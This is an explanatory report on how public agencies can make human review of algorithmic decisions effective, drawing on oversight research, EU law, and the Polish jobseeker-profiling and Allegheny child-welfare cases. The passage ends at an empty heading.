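# Enabling public officials to override algorithms: qualification, authority, accountability and administrative culture

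## What a human reviewer of an algorithm is asked to do

Public agencies use algorithms to help decide who receives a benefit, whom an inspector visits, or how much help an unemployed person gets. The algorithm calculates a score or picks a category from the data on file. Some of these programs are artificial intelligence trained on past cases, while others apply fixed rules that someone wrote years ago. Agencies usually have an official consider the output before it affects a citizen, and usually say that this official makes the final decision. Researchers and lawmakers call this arrangement human oversight. The reviewer is the official who sees an algorithm's output on a case and may accept, change or reject it.

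### One case, and the points at which the adviser can act

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman of 51 registers at an employment office after the warehouse where she worked closes. The office's profiling tool uses her age, schooling and work history to place her in the low-support group, because people with records like hers have mostly found work without help. This means she gets a phone call every two months and no training place. The adviser who interviews her learns that she has a back injury and cannot go back to warehouse work. The tool has no field for the injury, and the adviser thinks the placement is wrong.

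The adviser can first act at her desk, before the office records the placement. If the software allows it, she can pick another group and type a reason. The change may take effect at once or wait for a manager's signature. If she lets the placement stand, a letter goes out and the jobseeker can complain or appeal. A second official then opens the file, probably without having met the jobseeker. Months later, a quality team may review the case as part of a sample of closed cases. At any time, the adviser can also tell whoever runs the tool that it doesn't account for health, though this would help later jobseekers more than this one.

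Only review before a decision takes effect can spare the woman the loss altogether. For that reason, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, suggests that this stage may be the most consequential. Such review takes a lot of staff time, since someone has to look at every case or every case of some type. It can also still come too late. In the EDPS's example, a system picks out people for arrest and search, and an officer who then releases a wrongly chosen suspect has corrected the error after the harm.

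Review on appeal costs less because it covers only the cases that people contest, but people contest only the decisions they know about and object to. The jobseeker may not know that a tool placed her, and someone wrongly put in the high-support group has no reason to appeal. Sampling afterwards covers the cases that nobody contested and can show a pattern, such as a run of injured workers in the low-support group. It depends on records, and it does little for the individual unless the agency reopens her case. An agency that relies on appeals or samples instead of a check at the desk therefore has to accept that some people will live with a wrong decision for a while.

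### Discretion, override and automation bias

Discretion is the room that law and procedure leave an official to judge a case, and the two can leave different amounts. The employment statute may give the adviser wide discretion by requiring her to consider each person's circumstances, while the office manual leaves her almost none in practice because it lets her change a placement only to correct a data entry error.

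An override is a decision by the reviewer that departs from the algorithm's output. It is corrective if it replaces a wrong output with a right decision, and harmful if it replaces a right output with a wrong decision. The adviser can't be certain which kind hers would be. Perhaps most warehouse workers with back injuries find other jobs within a few months, and the training place would have helped somebody else more. Because an override can be either kind, the override rate, which is the share of reviewed cases that end in an override, is weak evidence on its own of whether the review works.

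Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated output as a shortcut instead of checking it carefully, or to miss what the automation does not flag. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) says this bias becomes more likely as a system performs better, because people then have good reason to put their attention elsewhere. Expertise offers limited protection. In a 2023 study described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings suggested by an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

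The adviser in the example looked at the case, found something the tool had missed, and disagrees with it. If she still leaves the placement as it is, the reason must be something other than automation bias, such as a manager who frowns on changes, a form that takes twenty minutes, or fear of the consequences if she is wrong. The EDPS reports that in the Polish jobseeker-profiling scheme of 2014 to 2019, some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides. Automation bias and unspoken disagreement both appear in the records as an output the reviewer accepted, but they need different remedies. Warning officials about automation bias helps those who accept an output without looking into the case, but not those who look, disagree and keep quiet.

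### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some action would avert it, she can carry out that action, she knows that the risk exists and what to do about it, and she wants to avert it. They derive four conditions from this and argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets all of them.

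Sterz and colleagues list causal power, or the power to intervene, first. The reviewer must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or at least to its effects. The power needed depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options" that only seem to give the reviewer influence, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where the reviewer's actions are ignored by default. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to alter how the algorithm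 was applied.

Having the power to decide also seems to affect how responsible people feel. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on the oversight of drones in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. This suggests that an official with nothing to decide may soon stop feeling responsible for the outcome. The experiment covered only one simulated task, though, and doesn't show that such an official would catch fewer errors.

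The second condition is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the decision at hand. The adviser needs to know roughly what the tool does, which data it had about this woman, what the low-support group means in practice, how to change the placement and what will happen if she does. She doesn't need perfect knowledge, but she needs to see the inputs as well as the result, because the only error in the example is that a fact was never entered.

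The third condition, self-control, means that the reviewer can choose any course of action open to her and follow it through. Most of the examples in Sterz and colleagues concern a person's state: severe lack of sleep, intoxication, a seizure, or a monitoring job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The EDPS restates the four conditions with "agency" in place of self-control, meaning that the operator must be able to override when appropriate. It says elsewhere that operators can exercise agency only if they do not fear consequences from their employer for doing so.

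The change affects how to judge an adviser who is rested and attentive but afraid of her manager. She has self-control in the narrower sense. Overriding is not a pseudo-option for her either, because Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from real options that are merely unattractive. On their account, her fear matters mainly under the fourth condition, because it distorts her intentions. On the regulator's account, she lacks agency and her employer has to supply it. The regulator's reading seems more useful for anyone organising review in a public agency, because it directs attention to how the employer treats people who override. The philosophical account better explains why an official who knew she could have acted still bears some of the responsibility.

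Finally, fitting intentions means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight. Malice is the obvious violation, as when a racist who oversees an admissions system marks down applicants of colour whom the system had ranked highly. In an office, a conflict of roles is more likely. Sterz and colleagues describe a human-resources manager who must both guard against unfair rankings and invite only the best candidates, and who finds that fairness would mean inviting people who look weaker on paper. The employment adviser faces a similar conflict if her office also measures her on how few training places she hands out. The EDPS gives the example of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients by matching their declared income against tax data. Staff could in theory override the debt notices, but management set targets that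 rewarded volume, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

Sterz and colleagues summarise these conditions by equating effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On a common philosophical view, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are what make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an agency that withholds any of them from its reviewers has no good moral ground for blaming the reviewers when an error gets through. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this as an account of legal liability. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting needs, which is a gap for anyone who has to decide whether eight minutes per case is enough.

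### What training can supply and what it cannot

Agencies that want better review tend to start with training, and the framework partly supports this. Of the sixteen factors Sterz and colleagues discuss, training is the only one they say could in principle promote all four conditions. It can show people examples of a system's errors so that they recognise others later, teach them to notice when their attention is slipping, and make clear what the job is for. However, training does little to increase causal power. A course can teach the adviser to use the override screen, but that doesn't help if there is no such screen or if her manager reverses every change.

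| Condition | What training can add | What only the agency can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Skill in using the controls that exist | An override that takes effect, permission to use it, enough time before the decision goes out |
| Access to information | Knowledge of the tool's limits and typical errors | The inputs on screen, access to the file and to the citizen, time to read |
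| Self-control or agency | Awareness of fatigue and of automation bias | A bearable caseload, a job that holds attention, no penalty for a reasoned override |
| Fitting intentions | A clear idea of what the review is for | Targets and roles that do not pull the other way |

The right-hand column combines inferences from the framework with the regulator's organisational advice, and nobody has measured it condition by condition. Sterz and colleagues say that the links between particular factors and the four conditions need considerable empirical research. Two of their entries still bear directly on public offices. Time pressure is the only inhibitor they list for both causal power and knowledge, because a reviewer cannot use an option that closes before she reaches it. Accountability may make a reviewer more careful because she has to explain herself, but if she must file a report after each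 override and doubts that she could justify one, she may let a wrong output pass.

Suitable intentions are the hardest of the four to secure from outside. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and the psychology of work, says that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely. In a public agency, though, many of the conflicting interests come from targets and duties that the agency itself sets and can change.

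### What the law requires, and from when

The European Union's most detailed rules are in the AI Act of 2024 and apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, including evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services. A profiling tool that runs on fixed, hand-written rules may fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

The Act splits the duty between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, here the employment office. Article 14 concerns the system's design. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply a system that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation,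 and to stop the system. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, the article also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with an exception for some police, migration and border uses.

The deployer's oversight duty is shorter. Article 26(2), as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Other paragraphs of the article require deployers to suspend a system when they have reason to consider that its use presents a risk within the Act's meaning. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where they control them, so reviewers can sample them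 later. They must tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Without knowing this, the jobseeker could hardly appeal against the placement on the right grounds.

Neither article binds the employment office yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law. Its preamble cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. A system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An office that already uses its tool and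 does not significantly change the design therefore has almost four more years to comply.

The same regulation softened the AI literacy duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the new text they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26(2) is therefore the stricter rule on what a reviewer must know, once it applies.

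Data-protection law already applies, whether or not the tool counts as AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under the European data-protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, an agency cannot avoid the article just by having an official click "confirm", because the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A procedure can look sound and still fall short of that test in practice. Police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART from 2017 to grade suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the decisions, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool, and it cites the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements.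 Where officials lean heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises treating the system as if it ran on its own and building the oversight accordingly. This advice is sensible, though the EDPS offers it as practical analysis and not as legal interpretation. Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and the law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, described them as still under negotiation after the AI part had passed.

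Other countries have similar rules. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of Article 22 and made "meaningful human involvement" the test of whether a decision is solely automated. Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making grades systems by impact and requires a human to make the final decision at the higher levels. In the United States, an Office of Management and Budget memorandum of April 2025 (M-25-21) required federal agencies to provide human oversight, trained operators and a route of appeal for "high-impact" AI. Governments have revised all of these rules at least once in recent years, so an agency should check the version in force before designing a procedure around it.

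### What the texts leave to the agency

The AI Act covers some of the four conditions far better than others. Sterz and colleagues match its duties on understanding and interpretation to epistemic access, and the power to disregard an output or stop the system to causal power and self-control. They find a gap even in epistemic access, because Article 14(4) mentions the system's output but not its input, which the adviser would need to see. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the Act, because it regulates conduct. Sterz and colleagues call the list in Article 14(4) a loose collection without much structural consistency, and expect that courts will have to work out what effective oversight means.

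The largest gap concerns authority. Article 26(2) requires reviewers to have it, but nothing in Article 26 defines it, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when carrying out the oversight measures. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time per case or specifies whether a manager may insist on approving each override, what reasons are sufficient for an override, or what may happen to an official whose override turns out badly. The GDPR test has the same limit, because it requires that the reviewer be able to change the decision but leaves it to the agency to ensure this.

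Organisations seem likely to interpret the requirement minimally. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article about smaller companies, the privacy professionals' association IAPP observes that teams asked for evidence under Article 26(2) point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A public agency could similarly name the adviser as reviewer, send her on a half-day course and add a line to her job description, but still require a signature from a manager who never gives it. It is unclear whether a court would accept this as "authority", and under the new dates nobody can bring that question to court under Article 26 before December 2027. Guidance may come sooner, since the European Union's amending regulation lists Article 26 among the subjects of the Commission's guidelines and directs the Commission to pay particular attention to the needs of local public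 authorities.

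## Finding out why officials do not override

A log may contain almost no overrides because of automation bias or because officials disagree with the algorithm without saying so. The algorithm may also be right nearly every time, or officials may be getting the result they want without recording an override. The agency has to find out which explanation applies before it redesigns anything. Poland's employment service is one case where the records were misleading.

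### The Polish profiling tool, 2014 to 2019

In 2014 Poland's labour ministry introduced a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles of assistance. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe it in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The program used 24 questions and filled in eight from data already on file, such as age, sex, education and length of unemployment. A counsellor interviewed the jobseeker, then chose answers to the rest from fixed lists. Each answer carried points, which a formula turned into scores for the person's "distance from the labour market" and "job readiness". The ministry refused to disclose the formula until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016.

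The profile determined what help a person could ask for. Profile I was for people who seemed likely to find work on their own. They had limited access to programmes but could apply for some attractive ones, such as a subsidy to start a business. Profile II opened the widest range of support. People in profile III, whom the software rated as having the least potential, could use none of the regular programmes. In theory they could join special schemes or outsourced services, but few offices offered any. *Poland*, an article by Jędrzej Niklas for AlgorithmWatch, reports that 2 to 5 per cent of the unemployed were in profile I, about two thirds in profile II and around 30 per cent in profile III.

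Counsellors had the formal power to change a jobseeker's profile, and the software let them do so. This mattered a great deal because jobseekers had no way to appeal against their profile and often did not know they had one. One man told the researchers that his counsellor had simply started asking questions, and that he had no idea which profile he had received.

Counsellors rarely used the power. They changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, according to a 2015 ministry letter cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. AlgorithmWatch reports early statistics of just under 1 per cent. Later research on the scheme puts corrections below 4 per cent, which may reflect a rise over time or a different way of counting.

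According to the same ministry letter, 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so about half the staff knew that the function existed and had used it successfully. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, and 0.58 per cent of 234 is between one and two. Many counsellors seem to have used the power once or twice and then stopped, which a lack of training in the software would not explain.

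The scheme ended for other reasons. The Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in 2018 the constitutional court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have determined which data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

### Why critical counsellors left the profile alone

Trust in the tool does not explain the low rate well. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to examine why staff who were critical of profiling were still reluctant to correct its results. It concluded that their reluctance depended on context, including national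 policy and how each office worked.

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, developed this into a framework, again using a mixed-methods study of the Polish tool. She argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on automation and neglected their circumstances. Her framework groups the factors under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish findings fit these headings reasonably well, although some could go under more than one.

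The ministry's policy had conflicting aims. It left the final decision to counsellors, but it had introduced the tool to make their decisions more uniform. Its handbook told counsellors they could change a profile when they sensed a discrepancy between a jobseeker's attitude and his answers. This guidance helps when a jobseeker seems to be lying, but less when the counsellor believes him and thinks the tool is wrong. The ministry could also see every change to a profile in the computer system. It had no direct command over the local offices, which belonged to local government, but counsellors knew it might ask them to account for a change.

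Organisational reasons for not overriding can involve time, managers and money. In December 2014 the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 about 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. If typing a justification took two minutes, an override would have lengthened a four-minute interview by half. AlgorithmWatch attributes the low override rate mainly to lack of time, and adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

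The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned changes to profiles. Fear of scrutiny may also explain this, since an office that changed many profiles would have stood out in the ministry's data. It is unclear how common such managers were, but AlgorithmWatch reports large differences between offices. In many areas the computer effectively made the decision, while in others staff treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. All of these offices used the same software under the same law, so a national average would have hidden much of this variation.

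Some offices had a financial reason to be content with the profiles. Offices with better results received extra funds, which they could pay out as staff bonuses, and this encouraged them to invest in the people most likely to find work. Profile III also reduced the workload, because staff might see someone in that profile only twice a year, while they met people in profile II as often as once a week. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that not having to look after the third group was a big plus because it left her time for people she could help, so she may not have been holding back any objection.

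Her remark is also relevant to professionalism, here meaning how officials understand their job and their responsibility for the result. Local staff seemed to believe that most people in profile III had registered only to get free health insurance. A counsellor who believes this will see little reason to question a placement in that group, even if she has plenty of time.

The software made it harder to change a profile than to accept it. Counsellors could accept a profile without giving a reason, but had to justify any change in writing. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded all changes. A busy counsellor probably took this as advice to leave the profile alone, even if the designer meant it as a neutral notice.

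*Human in the Loop* (OeAW, 2025), the Austrian Academy of Sciences' announcement of a seminar by Sztandar-Sztanderska, describes the Polish staff as "over-relying" on the algorithm. The word fits what they did, but it can wrongly suggest that they believed the algorithm's results, which many did not.

### Disagreement that leaves no trace

Counsellors entered most of the answers to the questionnaire, and some used this to influence a jobseeker's profile instead of overriding the algorithm. The ministry advised counsellors not to show jobseekers the questionnaire, so jobseekers could not see or correct the answers. In these cases, the record showed that the counsellor had accepted the algorithm's output, and it included no reason for the decision.

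The practice was not clearly separate from ordinary interpretation. One question, about what made it difficult for the person to take up work, had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness or a criminal record. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some counsellors ticked the nearest answer, such as "too much competition" for a man whom employers turned away because he had no address. Others asked further questions until they found a listed problem, such as poor health, that they could connect with the homelessness. Some decided that a homeless person belonged in profile III and made sure he was placed there, whatever the score.

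That last approach shows that a workaround can harm the citizen. The counsellor used her own judgement against the algorithm, as advocates of human review might wish, and excluded a homeless man from nearly all regular help without any record of why. In other cases, according to AlgorithmWatch, staff adjusted decisions to meet the jobseeker's expectations. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category and that unemployed people also tried to game the system.

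Officials can resort to workarounds even where an official route exists. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a case study of child welfare in the United States, describes an assessment that caseworkers had to repeat every six months. Doing it properly meant interviewing foster parents, relatives and teachers, but caseloads were too heavy for caseworkers to speak to anyone except the foster parents. A supervisor said that nobody needed to manipulate the algorithm, because caseworkers could request an exceptional rate for costs such as transport or therapy. The remark suggests that some caseworkers were manipulating it anyway. If the agency had asked only the supervisor, it would have learned that the procedure existed but little about whether caseworkers used it.

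### What a published override rate can tell an agency

Managers often want to know whether their own override rate is normal, but published figures are of limited help. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish police system for assessing the risk to women who report violence by a partner, found that officers departed from its result in 5 per cent of cases. That is about nine times the rate at which Polish counsellors changed profiles, according to the ministry's 2015 figure. The difference does not show that the Spanish review was better, since the rates would also differ if one tool were more accurate than the other.

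Agencies may also count different things. One may include every case in its total, while another counts only cases above a threshold where an override needs special approval. Officials who can edit a tool's inputs will tend to record fewer overrides than those whose tool draws everything from a database, even if both groups disagree with the results equally often. Comparisons within one agency avoid some of these problems. If two offices with similar clients use the same tool, and one changes 6 per cent of results while the other changes none, the agency could start by asking why they differ.

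### Pressure at a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced its Family Screening Tool in 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. When someone such as a teacher or relative calls the county's hotline, a call screener takes the details, searches public records and runs the tool. The tool uses hundreds of items of administrative data to score the risk, from 1 to 20, that the child will later be placed in care. The call screener then recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or higher, investigation is the default, and a supervisor who wants to close the report without one must follow an override procedure and explain why in writing.

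Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied how staff used the tool. They visited the office twice within two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched staff take 32 calls, asked them to think aloud when they made a decision, and then interviewed each person separately. To protect the participants, they left even the coded identifiers off some sensitive quotations.

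Several participants felt pressure not to disagree with the tool too often. They had attended or heard about monthly meetings where an internal analytics team discussed how often staff overrode high scores. Nobody knew whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but staff believed that in some months they had overridden too often. Some said they sometimes followed the score against their own judgement. One participant described high scores on reports that raised no immediate safety concern, and said "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

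Supervisors also felt pressure from caseworkers, who must investigate every report a supervisor accepts and had complained about investigations that seemed unnecessary. Caseworkers could not see the score, so a supervisor who had accepted a report because of it could not easily explain the decision to them. One supervisor closed a report with a middling score of 13 to avoid burdening them. An agency could miss this pressure if it interviewed only the people who use the tool.

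The designers had required a written explanation for overrides partly to make staff stop and think. Staff found writing it tedious and saw little value in it. Kawakami and colleagues report that wanting to avoid this work may sometimes have influenced decisions to accept a high score. The text box was also meant to collect feedback on wrong scores. Supervisors usually heard nothing back, and staff often found the replies that did come dismissive, since they tended to explain why the score was right. Some stopped sending feedback. Participants also thought that they now disagreed with the tool less than they once had. This resignation would look the same in the override log as growing confidence in the tool.

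Other disagreements were about what the score was for. It predicts events over two years, while hotline staff mainly want to know whether a child is safe now. Some of them would have thought a two-year forecast was the wrong basis for the decision even if it were perfectly accurate. A deputy director had instead attributed the staff's resistance to a lack of trust in a number on a screen.

Staff also knew little about how the tool worked, because the county had deliberately withheld details to stop them from manipulating the inputs. They experimented instead, betting on what a score would be or running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. One participant, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, avoided entering too many allegations when that might raise it unfairly. Withholding information had not stopped staff from adjusting inputs, and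 it had left them guessing about the effect.

The study had only thirteen participants, so it cannot show how many decisions the pressure changed. Kawakami and colleagues cite an earlier statistical analysis that found staff overriding many erroneous scores, so the pressure had not stopped all overrides. The study also does not establish that the analytics team wanted fewer overrides. But staff acted on what they believed about the monthly meetings, and the county could have learned of this belief by asking them.

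### A procedure for diagnosing an office

The EDPS has published a checklist for assessing whether human oversight can work in practice. The law firm DLA Piper considers it useful well beyond the EU institutions it was written for. It covers, for example, whether an organisation has a documented governance framework. Documents are a reasonable place to start, but they are not enough, since the Polish service already had a handbook, a formal power to override and a working function for doing so.

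A diagnosis therefore needs records and conversations, preferably in that order, because the records show whom to talk to. The person in charge should come from outside the officials' line of management and outside the team that runs the algorithm. In Allegheny, staff would hardly have told the analytics team that they feared the analytics team. The agency should collect:

- Overrides for at least a year, by official, team, office and type of output, with the share of officials who have never made one.
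- The time between opening a case and confirming the output, and the time it takes to complete an override.
- The history of changes to the inputs, including repeated runs on the same case and scores that bunch just beyond a cut-off.
- What happened to each override afterwards: whether a manager approved, delayed or reversed it, and whether anyone answered the written reason.
- Manuals, circulars, minutes of performance meetings, individual and team targets, and screenshots of every message that the software displays during an override.
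- A random sample of perhaps a hundred cases in which the official accepted the output, with the case notes.

The case notes are the best written evidence of unspoken disagreement. If the adviser in the employment office wrote "back injury, cannot return to warehouse work" and then confirmed the low-support group, she had noticed the problem. If the notes contradict the output in ten out of a hundred accepted cases, the agency has a rough minimum for how often officials see a reason to override it and do not. The estimate will be too low where officials have learned to keep their doubts out of the file.

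Interviews should include officials who override often, officials who never do, and above all officials who used to override but stopped. New staff can describe what colleagues told them about the tool in their first week. Frontline officials should speak without their team leader present, and team leaders without a senior manager, since the Allegheny supervisors also felt watched. Managers, the team that runs the algorithm, and the people who deal with the consequences of the decisions each need separate interviews. The Allegheny interviews averaged about 47 minutes, so most agencies could manage a dozen.

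Before the first interview, the agency should promise in writing not to discipline anyone for a workaround disclosed there. It should report results only for groups large enough that individuals cannot be identified. The interviewer should preferably watch the official handle a few cases first and then ask about particular events. Officials may answer yes to "Do you feel free to override?" out of politeness. It is more useful to ask about the last result that seemed wrong and what the official did about it, who would notice if she changed ten results this month, and whether she has ever altered an answer to get a different result. Managers should be asked whether they would step in at a certain number of overrides, and whether they have ever told anyone to make fewer. If they say there is no limit and their staff describe one, the agency has found a cause that it could not have found in its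 logs.

A small exercise can help show whether officials who do not override an algorithm agree with it. The agency gives officials twenty anonymised closed cases, shows them the algorithm's output and asks what they would decide if nobody could trace the answer. Suppose they depart from the output in 15 per cent of these cases but in only 1 per cent of their real work. Part of the gap will come from the exercise itself, because disagreeing has no consequences there and participants may be looking for errors. A gap that large would still suggest that something other than agreement keeps the override rate low in real work.

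The table matches common answers with the records that would support them. It draws on the Polish and Allegheny cases, and nobody has tested it as a diagnostic tool.

| What officials say | What the records may show | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| They cannot remember a wrong result | Confirmation within seconds, and case notes that contradict the output | Automation bias or too little knowledge of the tool, unless the notes support the output |
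| They did not know they could change it | Many officials with no overrides, in busy and quiet offices alike | Poor instructions or a function that is hard to find |
| They see errors but have no time | Fewer overrides in busy weeks | Caseload or a slow procedure |
| Someone is counting | A fall in overrides after a meeting or circular, or one team far below similar teams | Pressure from managers or monitoring |
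| They change the answers instead | Repeated runs, late edits, scores bunched beyond a cut-off | An override route that costs too much or exposes the official |
| Nobody reads their reasons | Written reasons that grow shorter, and no replies | Feedback that leads nowhere |
| The score measures the wrong thing | Overrides concentrated in one type of case | A conflict between the tool's purpose and the official's task |
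| The result makes their work easier | Overrides that mostly reduce work or improve performance figures | Targets and incentives |

Most offices will probably find more than one cause, and removing one may change little while another remains. If the Polish ministry had stopped requiring a written justification, each override would have taken less time. But the green warning would still have appeared on the screen, and a counsellor whose manager had forbidden changes would still have had a reason to tick a different answer instead of overriding the result.

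## Deciding whether human review can improve the decisions

An agency that removes the obstacles that keep officials from overriding an algorithm will probably get more overrides. This improves decisions only if enough of the new overrides correct errors. With more freedom, some officials who now let wrong results stand would also change results that were right.

### Two offices with the same override rate

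Suppose two offices each review 1,000 yes-or-no outputs from the same tool, and 100 of each office's outputs are wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one.

| | No review | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Right outputs overridden | 0 | 27 | 57 |
| Override rate | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
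| Errors left | 100 | 87 | 147 |

A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the offices apart, although Office A's overrides removed 13 errors and Office B's added 47. If Office B made twice as many overrides of the same quality, it would end with 194 errors.

Office B's staff did slightly better than chance at picking out the tool's errors. Because the tool is right nine times out of ten, 67 overrides picked at random would include about seven wrong outputs, and Office B's 67 included ten. But review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of all overrides are corrective, so Office B's overrides still made its decisions worse overall.

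A better tool is therefore harder to improve through review. Office A's staff catch 40 per cent of the wrong outputs and overturn 3 per cent of the right ones. If the supplier improved the tool until only 20 outputs in 1,000 were wrong, the same staff would correct 8 of them and overturn about 29 right ones. The office would end with about 41 errors, twice as many as the tool alone.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose Office B handles reports about children. In each of its ten corrective overrides, staff identified a child in danger, and each of its 57 harmful ones led to a needless visit by a social worker. An agency that considers a missed child ten times as bad as a needless visit would put the gain at 100 and the loss at 57, and would want to keep the review. The agency should choose this ratio before it sees the results, because almost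 any set of overrides can be made to look good by choosing the ratio afterwards.

Real agencies don't have this table. They know which outputs their staff overrode but usually not which outputs were wrong, and the decision itself often makes it impossible to find out. For example, if a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can learn whether the defendant would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The most useful field studies found at least a partial way around it.

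### Where reviewers caught errors

A software fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare screening tool let researchers study how staff responded to incorrect scores. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so hotline staff sometimes saw a score that ignored part of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores with corrected data and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. The study covered 11,802 referrals in which staff could choose whether to investigate.

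Staff were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent to investigation when the true score was higher, and about 30 per cent otherwise. Some referrals were missing the flag that makes investigation the default when they should have had it. Staff investigated these about as often as referrals that had the flag, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

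Staff were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all the referrals that the tool flagged and 57 per cent of those it flagged by mistake. They were more likely to override a mistaken flag, but they still investigated most of those families. The need for a supervisor's approval may explain part of this, but it does not explain why staff hardly corrected overestimates when the scores were below the highest levels.

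"Wrong" in this study means that the displayed score differed from the recalculated one, which is weak evidence of whether a child was in danger. The home visits offer some further support. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, social workers accepted more than half of the investigated families for services, compared with 15 per cent of the other families in that range. The caseworkers whom Kawakami and colleagues describe could not see the score, so the decisions to accept families are a fairly independent check. But a social worker may have reacted to the same recorded history that raised the corrected score.

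De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good result. Staff could open the original records, which held the correct data, and had time to read them. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. The study could not separate these influences, but *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) examined experience. Its data covered 76 screeners at the same hotline from December 2016 to December 2019. Eleven were senior staff who had worked there before the tool was introduced, 16 were junior staff who had started afterwards, and 49 were temporary.

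Senior staff recommended investigation more often than other staff at the same displayed score, even after Cheng and Chouldechova adjusted for the characteristics of the case. Junior staff kept closer to the score. Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience made screeners better or worse at compensating for the fault. With only 11 senior screeners, the study may have been too small to detect a modest difference, but an agency should not count on senior staff to catch what newer colleagues miss. The study also does not show whether senior staff were more vigilant or recommended more needless investigations, because it examined patterns in decisions and not their quality. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good data on which children were maltreated.

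### Where overrides made decisions worse

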